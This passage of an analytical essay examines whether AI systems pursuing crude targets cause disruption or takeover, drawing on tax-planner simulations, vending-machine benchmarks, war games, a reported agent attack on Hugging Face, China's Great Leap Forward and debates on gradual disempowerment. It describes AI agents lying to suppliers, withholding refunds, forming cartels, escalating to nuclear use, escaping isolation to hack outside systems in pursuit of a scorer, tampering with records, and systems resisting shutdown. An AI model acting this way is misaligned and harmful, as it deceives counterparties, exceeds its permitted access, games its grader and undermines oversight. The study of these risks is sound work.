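The researchers rewarded the planner for productivity multiplied by equality. Productivity is people's total income, a small-scale version of GDP. Equality is 1 if everyone has the same amount and 0 if one person has everything. Compared with an economy without taxes, the trained planner raised equality by 47 per cent and lowered productivity by 11 per cent, so the product of the two rose by about 31 per cent (1.47 × 0.89 ≈ 1.31).

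Every tax schedule in the comparison lowered productivity, although the AI planner's lowered it least. Among these options, a planner rewarded only for productivity would therefore have done best by abolishing taxes. That would have left people as unequal as the market made them, which is far from a catastrophe. The planner could only set tax rates, so it had no way to starve anyone or seize their houses. The simulated taxes also didn't fund schools, roads or police, so the trial is weak evidence of how abolishing taxes would affect output in a real country.

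A later version, *The AI Economist* (2021), compared the planner with the Saez formula, a standard method for calculating optimal tax rates. The planner beat the formula on equality times productivity by over 12 per cent in an economy of four people and by 8.6 per cent in an economy of ten. The best policies also differed between versions of the simulated world.

*ADAGE* (2025) shows the effect of the target most clearly. Its planner was rewarded for the lifetime welfare of simulated households, and it improved on the free market because people worked less. A planner rewarded for output would have treated the drop in working hours as a loss and tried to reverse it.

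Other researchers have since replaced the purpose-built planner with a language model. *TaxAgent* (2025) reports that such a planner achieved the best social outcome of four tax systems, with more equality and little loss of productivity. *LLM Economist* (2025) also uses language models for the workers. Each of its 100 simulated workers chooses to work between 0 and 100 hours a week, while a planner adjusts seven tax rates to improve social welfare. Workers played by language models may not respond to taxes as people would, which limits how much a finance ministry can learn from either result.

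These researchers all wanted good tax policy, so they gave their planners a better target than output. Their work shows that if designers can measure a second quantity, adding it to the target changes what a planner does. It gives much less evidence about what planners do with a crude target, and none about planners with the power to do serious damage.

### Running a business for money

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, built a benchmark in which a language model runs a simulated vending machine. It orders stock, sets prices and deals with suppliers by email. The model's target is its bank balance, which is cruder than social welfare.

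The first failures came mostly from poor judgement rather than greed. *Vending-Bench* (2025) describes a run in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an early Anthropic model, was unable to stock its vending machine. It looked for a support team that did not exist, then announced that it was closing the business. When fees kept arriving, it sent an emergency email about unauthorised charges. None of these actions helped its balance, so its target does not explain them.

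Later models ran the business much better. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the harder second version of the test, which lasts a simulated year, includes suppliers who try to exploit the agent, and averages each model's score over five runs. Andon Labs told the agents to do "whatever it takes" to maximise their balance.

In a vending-machine simulation in early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 earned far more than its rivals, partly by cheating. According to the unofficial site Claude World, it told one supplier that it bought 500 units a month "exclusively from you" and got a 40 per cent discount, although it was also buying from competitors. It also avoided paying refunds, and at the end of the simulated year it listed this among its successful strategies because it had saved hundreds of dollars. In a version with several competing machines, Futurism reports, it organised a cartel that raised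 the price of bottled water to $3. It also steered rivals towards expensive suppliers and denied it months later.

All of these tactics can raise a bank balance if nobody checks, so the crude target probably explains part of the behaviour. The instruction to do whatever it takes also sounded like permission. An employee would usually understand that fraud was still forbidden, but a model could reasonably interpret the phrase as part of a game. The suppliers and customers were simulated, so no real person lost a refund.

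Results from later Claude models suggest that training also matters. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and a third model, Mythos Preview, had all formed cartels, lied about refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. On the same benchmark, Opus 4.8 only fixed prices, did so less often, and earned less. Honesty may have reduced its earnings, but at its highest effort setting it also had to condense its memory more than twice as often, and it did badly on another Andon Labs benchmark.

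In June 2026, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* described a return to deceptive negotiation and attempts to gain power. Claude Fable 5 told a supplier about a cheaper offer that did not exist, and planned to turn a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. In separate business simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. The benchmark still rewarded money, so the differences between these models must come largely from how Anthropic trained them, or from chance in a small number of runs.

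Fable 5's plan to control its competitor's supply of snacks is a small example of seeking control as a means to another goal, in this case making money. Condition 3 of the takeover claim describes this pattern. But controlling a rival's supply is an ordinary commercial tactic, and the plan did not require keeping secrets from the model's owners or resisting shutdown.

In July 2026 Andon Labs had three models from different companies, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, run competing vending machines in a simulation. The models could email one another under pseudonyms, and they began coordinating prices once they learned that their machines would compete on a busy street in San Francisco, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Opus 5 finished with the highest average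 balance, $11,182. It broke 11 agreements, invented offers from other suppliers and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds, according to Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation*.

The broken agreements are a poor measure of harm, because customers usually gain when a member of a cartel undercuts it. The invented offers and ignored complaints are more worrying. Retail Systems also reports that the models apparently knew they were in a simulation. If so, some of the dishonesty may have been role-play. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* similarly cautions that the result does not prove the model would behave this way in a live business.

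A useful trial would use the same model and machine but add an instruction to pay valid refunds and obey competition law. If the misconduct stopped, the wording of the target would explain most of it. If it continued, training would be the more likely cause.

Agents that pursue money can also be bad at making it. *AutoVend* (2026) gave five language-model agents a network of vending machines, where each restocking trip cost money. Four of them did worse than a simple rule for managing stock.

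### Playing for territory

Strategy games are the closest thing to an experiment in which AI agents are given territory as their target. In Diplomacy, players win by capturing supply centres on a map of Europe. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) had language models with no special training play the full game, including private negotiations. The models made promises, schemed and betrayed one another, as good human players do.

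Alliances may also have restrained the models. OpenAI's o3 stayed on good terms with other players even as its army grew. When Duffy and colleagues removed negotiations, o3's lead over another strong model, Kimi-K2, rose from 0.65 points to 3.1. The researchers suggest that o3 had held back from taking its allies' land. If so, its relationships affected how it played for territory, though this may be because allies are useful.

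Games modelled on *Civilization*, in which players build an empire over thousands of years, more closely resemble running a country. Civilization VI, which *CivBench* (2026) uses to test language models, has six kinds of victory, and only one depends on conquering everyone. In *SAGA* (2026), agents divided their resources among six areas, such as technology, the military and city development, and their only feedback was a final score. Most sacrificed city development first. A model with better planning tools developed its cities more and had the highest average score, which suggests that the others neglected their cities because they planned poorly.

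*Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn* (2026) examines how far the current score in a strategy game can mislead. In Freeciv, an open-source game of this type, one position can have a higher score than another now but a lower score later. Across eight strategy games, this happened in between 8 and 68 per cent of the pairs of positions compared. An agent trained to raise its current score would therefore often choose the position that leads to a lower score later. The researchers trained a model to predict which position would do better in future, and it was right 77.5 per cent of the time. They then used its predictions as rewards when training an agent to play. A planner rewarded for GDP growth every quarter would face the same problem, but fixing it would only make the planner better at raising GDP.

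### Simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, against each other and against copies of themselves. Each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital. A side won outright by gaining a large enough lead in territory.

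The models escalated in almost every game. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of games and threatened a strategic nuclear attack in 76 per cent. Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model chose any of them. The most conciliatory action that any model chose was to return all forces to their starting positions, which made up 6.9 per cent of the actions taken.

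Full nuclear war occurred three times. GPT-5.2 caused two of these wars by accident, because the simulation sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and multiple tactical strikes in the other. Gemini deliberately chose full nuclear war in the remaining case.

The rules encouraged this behaviour. The side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the difference in escalation, and civilian deaths did not affect the territory score. In this respect the scoring resembles a territory maximiser's objective, although the models saw only descriptions of the actions, not their numerical values. Payne also notes that the simulation gives the leaders no stated ultimate goal, so the models were not simply following an order to maximise land.

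Role-play probably influenced the models' choices too. Payne told one side that its leader was unpredictable and ambitious, with a high tolerance for risk. Gemini chose nuclear war in a scenario where it was told that the side that struck first would probably survive and the side that hesitated would face annihilation. A person playing that part in a war game might well do the same. The study had no human group for comparison, but Payne cites Lamparth and colleagues (2024), who found language models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis.

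In a scenario about keeping the trust of allies, Claude and Gemini escalated to strategic nuclear threats, and the game ended after 16 turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played the same scenario for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, even though one side was slowly losing territory. The rules and roles don't explain this difference. Payne suspects that training on human ratings made GPT-5.2 less likely to escalate, but has no access to the details of that training.

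### How much the wording matters

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) tested whether a more detailed instruction would reduce escalation. They adapted a war game by Rivera and colleagues (2024), in which eight simulated nations choose from 27 actions over 14 days. A small open model, Mistral-7B, played every nation. Each action had an escalation score, from −2 for actions such as peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation. Elbaum and Panter added fewer than 50 words to an instruction of about 1,800, asking the model either to balance its objectives against the risk of provoking others or to think about ways to de-escalate.

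The table compares their results with changes of wording in the other two studies.

| Change | What the researchers measured | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| War game: balance objectives and risks | Average escalation score | 6.37 | 4.61 |
| War game: consider de-escalation | Average escalation score | 6.37 | 2.76 |
| Diplomacy: more aggressive instructions | Share of Mistral-Small's orders to stay put | 58.9% | 24.1% |
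| Diplomacy: more aggressive instructions | Wins by Devstral-Small | 3 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Nuclear crisis: scenarios with a deadline | GPT-5.2's games with tactical nuclear use | 17% | 100% |

Small changes in wording had large effects. The last row is the least certain because the scenarios with deadlines also described graver threats, and Payne accepts that the study can't fully separate their effects. Even so, a tester who had seen only the open-ended games could have concluded that GPT-5.2 was safely restrained.

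Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, but their evidence is too narrow to support this. They tested one small model and did not measure whether the nations achieved their objectives, so the gentler instruction may have worked partly by making the nations give up. This is a serious gap, because restraint can lead to defeat. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight with a deadline. In Diplomacy, the winning instructions described the model's units as "conquistadors, not castle guards". A government competing with others would have a reason to choose the more aggressive wording.

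Results also vary with the model. Elbaum and Panter report that in a study by Rivera and colleagues, the most escalatory model was the only one not trained on human feedback. They also describe a study by Jensen and colleagues in which models given the same questions differed widely, and were most aggressive when told to act as the United States or the United Kingdom. The model's training, its assigned role and the wording of its instructions can each change the result, so no single escalation rate describes how language models behave.

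### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 AI agents pursuing a simple target did harm outside a simulation. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking ability. Each agent had to attack a test program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data as proof. The instructions prohibited any other method, but the benchmark's developers estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs could not be broken into through the specified weakness.

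OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and gained access to private databases and software. About 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, running without the filters that normally block dangerous cybersecurity requests.

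The agents divided up the work. One passed its notes to a successor with a larger computing budget, which then assigned jobs to other agents. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) calls the result a "sprawling hierarchy", but METR also found agents ignoring instructions, overwriting each other's work and complaining about it.

METR used AI tools to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Ninety-seven were seeking access to the scorer (the program that would mark their work) or information about it. This was the main motive for about 60 per cent, while about 30 per cent were mainly seeking solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The figures are approximate because METR's team had only six days at OpenAI and did not carefully check the classifications.

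The agents focused so heavily on the scorer because they mistakenly believed it would examine their records and disqualify them for working out the correct answers by a forbidden route. OpenAI had not set up that check, so the agents could have cheated successfully by submitting the answers they already had, without attacking Hugging Face.

A pass mark is a crude target, and when a benchmark's tasks are impossible, an agent can get one only by cheating. But the instruction was not crude, since it also specified which method to use. Many of these agents knew what people meant, as the earlier objection from understanding held that a capable system would. One reasoned that attacking outside systems was "outside intended scope", then continued because its task was impossible and its peers were doing it. A few showed some restraint. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email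 a researcher under false pretences. METR found no agent that tried to alert a human.

Role-play explains less here than in the war games, because in their reasoning the agents described a security breach at Hugging Face as real and called the owner of a private dataset a "real researcher". Nobody had given them permission either, although they were being tested on hacking with the usual filters off, which made an attack easier to attempt. Poor judgement about the scorer contributed, but better judgement would only have led them to cheat in ways that were harder to notice.

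The agents also do not seem to have acted as 1,200 separate maximisers. Some gave up their own chance of passing to run risky experiments for the group. One OpenAI researcher pointed out that agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they accepted assignments from strangers. Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents already active on the message board when the attack began quickly joined it. Nearly all of these agents were copies of one model and very few objected, which is relevant to the hope that AI systems would keep each other in check.

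The incident gives some support to the idea that agents seek power as a means to other goals. Of the 100 agents METR classified, 66 had a broader interest in gaining credentials or shared infrastructure. At least a fifth of the agents whose records METR examined were interested in tampering with those records, though to deceive the scorer and only rarely to deceive people. METR does not report that any agent planned to take lasting control of anything. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, after many had already stopped running.

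The written instructions told agents to stay within the rules, so their tendency to seek a passing score anyway probably came from training. That would fit the earlier evidence that systems can learn to seek a grader's approval. This is an inference, because METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose. OpenAI could test it by giving the same model impossible tasks and adding only an instruction that an honest report of failure would count as a pass. If the agents then stopped cheating, the scoring rule would be the main cause. If they kept cheating, the habit would be in the model, and a better-worded target would not be enough to remove it.

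## Large-scale harm without a takeover

The agents that attacked Hugging Face did damage without trying to take lasting control. A failure of that kind on a national scale would not require a coup, so the disruption claim is easier to test against history than the takeover claim. Governments have forcefully pursued output targets, and in at least one case this caused mass death.

### Grain and steel in the Great Leap Forward

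In 1958 Mao Zedong's government began the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise China rapidly. One slogan was a promise to overtake Britain in steel production within 15 years. Villagers built furnaces in fields and back yards, but most could produce only unusable pig iron. The government also gave most counties a grain-yield target based on their location. *Radical Target Setting and China's Great Famine* (Liu and Zhou, 2017) describes all of these targets as seemingly unrealistic.

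Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, cite estimates of 16.5 to 45 million deaths in the famine that followed. A few published estimates fall outside that range, but nearly all are in the tens of millions. Scholars most often mention a figure of about 30 million, according to *How much schizophrenia do famines cause?*, which compares five famines.

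The targets contributed to the famine partly by shifting resources away from farming. An, Li and Yang explain in *China's Great Leap Forward or Backward* that the government greatly overestimated how productive collective farms would be, so it diverted labour and other resources to industry and took so much grain that peasants had too little food to keep working productively.

The targets also encouraged false reports. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) documents how local officials competed to exaggerate their harvests because Mao wanted to hear that the campaign was working. In Henan province, the party leader Wu Zhipu claimed a 1958 harvest about 60 per cent larger than the real one. Fan and colleagues find that such reports kept the central government from recognising the famine or organising systematic relief until two years after it began.

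Meng and colleagues also found, more surprisingly, that the countryside as a whole had enough food. After the government took its share of the 1959 harvest, an average of about 2,329 calories a day remained per rural person. By a deliberately generous estimate, people needed 804 to stay alive and 1,871 for heavy work and healthy child development. So the deaths must have resulted from very unequal access to food. During the famine, death rates were higher in regions that produced more grain per person, which was not true in other years.

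Their explanation is the way the government collected grain. Planners decided in advance how much each region would hand over, usually using harvest figures at least two years old. They took a larger share from productive regions and did not reduce the amount when a harvest failed. Meng and colleagues illustrate this with two farming regions and a city, each needing 100 tons of food. Planners expect a poor harvest one year in five and set deliveries to give each place the same amount of food on average.

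| Place | Normal harvest | Poor harvest | Delivery every year | Food in a normal year | Food in a poor year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Region A | 250 | 200 | gives 106 | 144 | 94 |
| Region B | 170 | 136 | gives 29 | 141 | 107 |
| City | 0 | 0 | receives 134 | 134 | 134 |

Even the poor harvest comes to 336 tons, more than the 300 that the three places need. Region A grows the most but still goes hungry, because it loses more tons than region B when harvests fall by 20 per cent, and it must still deliver the full amount.

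Meng and colleagues roughly estimate that this mechanism caused 32 to 43 per cent of the famine deaths. The percentages are uncertain because the official harvest figures were unreliable, and the researchers had to estimate harvests from weather, land and population. Even the higher figure leaves more than half of the deaths to other causes, such as the zeal of provincial leaders.

Local leaders had often under-reported harvests to keep grain back, or over-reported them to win promotion. The fixed deliveries gave them less reason to lie, because the amount a region owed did not depend on that year's report. But this also meant that an honest report of a failed harvest could not reduce the amount. A government that fixed an AI system's orders in advance, to stop the system from gaming its reports, would face the same trade-off.

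The Great Leap Forward shows that a crude target can contribute to mass death without a capable optimiser. It is weaker evidence about what a capable one would do, because the famine also reduced output. Starving people were too weak to farm properly and had eaten much of the seed and some of the unripe crop, so the 1960 harvest fell again. A well-informed system maximising grain production would have left its farmers enough to eat. Such a system is dangerous when harming people raises output, so the risk depends heavily on whether production still needs people.

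### Officials promoted for growth

From the late 1970s China's leaders pursued growth by different means, and local officials had career reasons to deliver it. Hongbin Li and Li-An Zhou found in 2005 that provincial leaders whose economies grew faster between 1979 and 1995 were more likely to be promoted. But in 2012 Victor Shih, Christopher Adolph and Mingxing Liu found that connections to senior figures and success in collecting revenue earned leaders a higher party rank, and found no sign that growth did. The incentive may have been stronger at lower levels of government.

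Much of the growth was real, and hundreds of millions of people escaped extreme poverty. But local governments borrowed heavily to build roads, industrial parks and housing, some of which stood empty. A national audit put their debts and guarantees at 17.9 trillion yuan in mid-2013, roughly 30 per cent of that year's GDP. Some of the reported growth was false. In 2017 the governor of Liaoning admitted that the province had falsified its fiscal figures for several years. A year later Inner Mongolia admitted inflating its industrial output, and the Binhai district of Tianjin cut its stated GDP for 2016 by about a third.

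Pollution is the hardest part of this record to classify. The Global Burden of Disease study attributed about 1.2 million Chinese deaths in 2010 to outdoor air pollution. A few decades at that rate would kill as many people as the famine did. Growth targets were only one cause, since households burned coal for heating and a growing economy would have polluted even without them. Life expectancy also rose throughout the period. The pursuit of growth probably left people better off overall than they would have been without it, although it contributed to a very large number of deaths.

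In December 2013 the Communist Party told its personnel departments to stop ranking officials by growth alone, and a few months later the premier declared a "war on pollution". Fine-particle pollution fell by about 40 per cent over the following decade, but the debts have been harder to reduce.

### Why one case became a famine

The Chinese state had far more power over people's food in 1959 than local officials had over anything in the 2000s. It had abolished private farms and banned private grain reserves, and villagers ate in communal kitchens. An official in the 2000s who wanted a new factory could seize land and press banks for loans, but still needed investors and workers, who had other choices.

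Bad news was also easier to suppress during the famine than during Beijing's smog in the 2010s. In July 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, warned other leaders about the famine. Meng and colleagues argue that if the other leaders had believed Peng, the government could have taken less grain that autumn and saved lives. Mao instead removed Peng from office and began a campaign that purged or punished more than three million party members. An official who noticed empty granaries that winter had good reason to keep quiet. In the 2010s, censors could suppress a newspaper story about smog, but people in Beijing could see it, and the American embassy published hourly readings.

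In 1959, the Chinese government prevented villagers from moving to regions with more food. By the 2000s, a province could lose workers if it treated them badly enough. Tens of millions had moved to other provinces for better wages, although the household registration system still denied many of them public services.

Correction was slow both times. Local governments polluted for decades before the central government acted firmly. The planners of 1959 were about a year behind, but a village that has run out of grain can last only weeks. The government began to respond systematically in the summer of 1960, after a large share of the victims had died, and ended the famine in 1961 by sending large amounts of grain to the countryside. It used up 30 million tons of reserves and became a net importer of grain. Whether a correction comes in time depends on how fast the harm develops as well as how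 fast officials react.

Two episodes from one country can't show how much each of these differences mattered. Other famines give some support to the idea that coercion is important. Meng and colleagues note that over 60 per cent of famine deaths in the twentieth century occurred in economies without markets, including the Soviet famine of 1932–33 and the North Korean famine of the 1990s. Markets don't always prevent famine, though. One reason for the Bengal famine of 1943 was that rural labourers could not afford food from places with a surplus.

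An AI system that allocated a country's food and could punish people for storing their own would recreate much of the situation of 1959, whatever its target. A system that only advised officials on which factories to subsidise would be more like the later case.

### Many systems pursuing what is easy to measure

In both Chinese cases, the central government could change the target once it understood the harm. In 2019 Paul Christiano described a failure in which nobody could do that. It involves many AI systems across the economy and government, none of which needs to start out with a plan to seize power.

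Christiano's account begins with the difference between tasks that are easy to improve by trial and error and tasks that are not. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages, see which ones work and improve them. Helping Bob work out whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants is much harder to improve this way, because no quick result shows whether the help was good. Machine learning can improve performance on both tasks, but Christiano expects it to do much more for the first.

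Firms and governments would therefore give AI systems measurable targets, such as profit, reported crime or voters' satisfaction. At first this would work well. Later, companies would raise profits by manipulating customers and capturing regulators, and police systems would lower reported crime by discouraging complaints. This is Goodhart's law applied across society. People would notice some of these problems and fix them with better measures and extra rules. As the economy became harder to understand, they would need AI systems to find the problems and propose the rules, and would again choose those systems by measurable results.

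Christiano expects people to become richer for a while, so reasonable observers could disagree about whether anything was wrong. Countries that slowed down would fall behind. Eventually, attempts at reform would meet opposition from "the collective optimization of millions of optimizers pursuing simple goals". Human intentions would have only a little influence on the future.

In this scenario, people would lose control rather than starve. Christiano thinks developers could probably train systems not to kill people in obvious ways, and that any videos of the systems' actions would look fine to human raters even after things had gone badly wrong. To understand the problem, people would have to understand an economy too complicated for them to follow. In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano expects the most likely dangers to arise in a world where very few humans understand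 the most important areas of activity.

The same 2019 account includes a more violent ending, a takeover by systems that have come to seek influence for themselves. They behave well while that gains them trust, then stop when a war or a cyberattack leaves people unable to recover from many failures at once. Christiano described these outcomes as ways things could go wrong if people failed to solve alignment, but thought people would probably solve it well enough to avoid catastrophe.

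### Ngo's objection and Christiano's answer

Richard Ngo doubted that anything would push society so hard towards simple measures. Politicians say they want growth, but they ignore most of what economists recommend for raising GDP. Voters pay little attention to legislation, and police forces and ministries are hard to change. Ngo thought most important institutions were in little danger of optimising too much, and he would have welcomed politicians trying harder to raise GDP or reduce atmospheric carbon. Large technology companies also have enough cash to survive without taking every profitable risk, and governments can punish them for serious harm.

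Ngo also questioned whether a system could be both simple-minded and dangerous. A system that used extortion would need to predict whether a threat would lead to an arrest months later. It could hardly learn that by trial and error, so it would need general reasoning about the world. But developers could probably teach a system with that ability to pursue vaguer and better goals, just as people can follow vague instructions. And if millions of systems pursued different simple goals, Ngo expected their effects mostly to cancel out instead of pushing society in one direction.

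Christiano answered that the argument required only that measurable goals become easier to achieve relative to other goals, not that politicians become more ambitious or competition fiercer. Organisations that pursued measurable goals would then succeed more often and control a growing share of resources, whatever politicians did.

Suppose organisations with purely measurable goals control 10 per cent of a country's resources. If their resources grow by 5 per cent a year and everyone else's by 3 per cent, they will control half after about 114 years. If AI raises their growth rate to 15 per cent while everyone else's stays at 3 per cent, they will control half after about 20 years. Weak pressure today therefore does not rule out rapid change later. But the result depends on the gap between the growth rates, and AI would also help charities, courts and voters pursue goals that are hard to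 measure.

Ngo replied that optimising for a measure often backfires. A firm that maximises this year's revenue is more likely to go bankrupt than one that aims for revenue it can sustain. Christiano pointed out that long-term revenue and survival are also easy to measure. That is true, but a firm trying to survive for decades has more reason to keep its customers and obey the law than one focused on the next quarter. It is less clear that this protects people who are neither customers nor voters.

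Ngo and Christiano also disagreed about how well people could check systems after training. Training needs feedback that is easy to collect thousands of times, whereas people deciding whether to keep using a system can inspect it much more carefully. Ngo therefore thought that inspection could expose a system that had learned to exploit the training feedback. Christiano expected a smaller difference between training feedback and inspection, because developers would choose training methods that produced good inspection results. If training used people's judgements of a plan after a week, and inspectors judged it after a year, a system might do well on both and still cause harm that took a century to appear. Inspectors would probably discover inflated crime figures within the year, but they might miss a slow decline in a country's schools.

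Ngo had read Christiano's original account as a warning about narrow systems without goals of their own, which Christiano had not intended. Ngo later added a note that he no longer fully endorsed that part of his criticism. The correction weakens the claim that such systems would lack the necessary general intelligence, but it does not affect the evidence that politicians neglect GDP. That evidence makes it less likely that a democratic government would tell an AI system to raise GDP whatever the consequences. However, some governments, such as China's, do reward officials for meeting growth targets.

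*Critiquing "What failure looks like"* raises a historical objection. In the late 1940s the mathematician George Dantzig invented an efficient method for solving a large class of optimisation problems, and he later used it on a computer to plan his diet. The first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. After he removed vinegar from the options, the next included 200 bouillon cubes a day. Several rounds later he gave up and chose a diet by common sense.

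The story shows that people can recognise an absurd answer and refuse to follow it. But a government might lack Dantzig's advantages. He understood food, read the plan before eating anything, and could go back to ordinary meals. A minister given a million-line budget would find an absurd item like the vinegar much harder to spot.

### How the failure could become permanent

A disaster can be reversible, as the famine was, but Christiano's account depends on people being unable to take back control. In *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, Clarke (2020) examines why they might fail to do so. Companies and governments that stopped using harmful systems might lose to rivals that continued, so each would wait for the others to stop first. People who profited from the systems would lobby against restrictions. Others would sincerely doubt there was a problem, especially because the metrics the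 AI systems were pursuing would all be improving.

Clarke thinks these obstacles could delay a correction but expects a permanent failure to need something more. One possibility is that society comes to depend on AI systems. If they did the work of most doctors, lawyers and managers, universities might close the courses that trained people for those jobs. Society would then struggle to switch the systems off even after everyone agreed that it should, much as it would struggle to give up electricity. The other possibility is that the systems would resist being switched off, because losing influence would lower their scores. Rohin Shah, commenting on the post, considered dependence and resistance the main reasons to expect a permanent failure.

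Clarke finds partial precedents in history. Farming communities could support more people and displaced foragers, even though farmers may have been less healthy. Once populations had grown and people had lost foraging skills, they could not easily go back. In New Zealand, Māori chiefs sold land to the British for tools and guns. Each tribe had good reason to trade, because its rivals might otherwise be better armed, and many Māori gained at first. By 1872 British settlers had enough land and power to override Māori wishes through broken agreements, confiscation and war.

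One critic objected that these mechanisms explain why society might be unable to give up AI, but not why it would be unable to improve the AI it had. When YouTube's system for maximising clicks caused problems, for example, YouTube changed it to take account of what viewers said they valued, without abandoning recommendations. The critic concluded that none of Clarke's mechanisms would cause an existential catastrophe through misaligned AI without AI systems that seek power.

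Christiano largely agreed, and described power-seeking by misaligned systems as the main way such a failure would become permanent. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he said that once people had made a collective system much more powerful than themselves, they would have no other options, and the system could clearly stop them from reversing its changes. The claim that the failure would be permanent therefore shares much of its basis with the takeover claim. The systems could acquire power gradually and legally, but they would still have to use it to stop people from taking back control.

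The objection is weaker against lasting harm in general. Farming harmed people's health at first, but it persisted because it helped human communities compete with one another. No AI was involved, and the harm was far from an existential catastrophe. Disruption can also do permanent damage even if people switch the system off the next day. A government that abandons a growth target cannot bring back an extinct species or the people who died while the target was in force.

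### When economies and states stop needing people

The more recent *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) tries to explain how humans could lose control for good even if no AI system sought power. It starts from the observation that economies and governments serve people fairly well at present, partly because of voting and consumer choice. It suggests that these institutions' need for human labour may matter more, though it is less visible.

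About 60 per cent of US GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent. Companies therefore need people as both workers and customers. If AI does the work more cheaply, companies will need people less in both roles, and the economy could come to resemble the machine economy described earlier. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a mild version, in which people stay rich but lose influence, from a severe one, in which AI firms outbid them for land and energy until many cannot afford necessities.

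Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about the state. Governments have needed citizens to pay taxes and serve in armies, which gave rulers a reason to educate them and extend their rights. Soldiers and police officers could also refuse orders, and the threat of unrest limited what rulers could do. A government that taxed AI companies and used automated security forces would depend much less on its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with countries that live on oil revenue, where governments can often ignore the public more easily.

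Kulveit and colleagues accept that taxing AI companies to give people an income could keep people comfortable, but they warn that this would make the state, rather than the economy, responsible for protecting them. Citizens who now pay for the government would instead depend on it for income, just as its other reasons to listen to them were disappearing. Companies would also use their wealth to influence politics and culture, so weakness in one institution could spread to the others. Countries or firms that kept people in charge might also lose out to competitors that did not.

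Each AI system could do exactly what its owner asked while the combined result moved further from what most people wanted. The argument answers part of the objection to Clarke. People would be unable to correct the problem because the remaining human decision-makers would have little reason to do so, or because those who tried would lose out to competitors.

It is less clear why this would disempower everyone. If AI systems reliably followed their owners' instructions, the owners would still control a great deal, and few of them would want the whole economy to serve machines. They could also use AI advice to foresee a bad outcome and agree to avoid it. Kulveit and colleagues can reply that less careful rivals would displace owners who restrained their systems. Whether this would happen depends on how strong competition remains, and governments already limit competition through labour and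 safety laws. The argument is more convincing about ordinary citizens losing power to owners and rulers than about humanity as a whole losing power to AI.

Enslaved people, women and colonised peoples gained rights although they began with little power. Ngo's earlier writing on inequality attributes most of these gains to the moral concerns of elites and the wider public, not to improvements in their bargaining position. Britain, for example, ended its slave trade at great expense. If this is right, usefulness to the state is not the only thing that protects people. However, slaveholders kept enslaved people alive because they needed their labour, and there is little precedent for how a state would treat a population whose labour it did not need at all. Norway shows that oil wealth need not destroy a democracy, but it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, and its citizens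 still work and pay taxes.

Other critics question the assumptions about technology. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) examines two gradual scenarios, one of them from Kulveit and colleagues, and finds that such accounts assume AI progresses without interruption while humans gradually lose power. That assumption matters because partial automation may leave people with considerable leverage. If machines could do 90 per cent of the work in a port but not the rest, the remaining dockworkers could still close the port by striking. They would lose that leverage only when machines could do the last tasks too. Progress in 2026 has been fast enough to make full automation a serious possibility for computer work, but farming, nursing and building also require machines that can do physical work cheaply and reliably.

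### Whether AI strengthens or weakens the brakes

The famine ended partly because it undermined the government's aims. Hungry workers grew less food, and the party had drawn much of its support from the countryside. This kind of check works even if leaders are indifferent to suffering, as long as they need the people who are dying. Machines that could replace farmers and factory workers would remove the check, since output could then keep rising during a famine.

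The first safeguard to fail in 1959 was accurate information, which AI could greatly improve. A system with satellite images could have estimated the harvest within weeks, without relying on reports from frightened officials. A flexible system could also have reduced each region's deliveries as soon as the harvest fell, which would have prevented most of the deaths that Meng and colleagues attribute to fixed procurement. But if the system that runs the economy also compiles the statistics and is rewarded for good ones, it has an incentive to mislead the people who check it. Even if the system reports accurately, a government could retrain it to suppress bad news, much as Mao dismissed a minister for bringing it.

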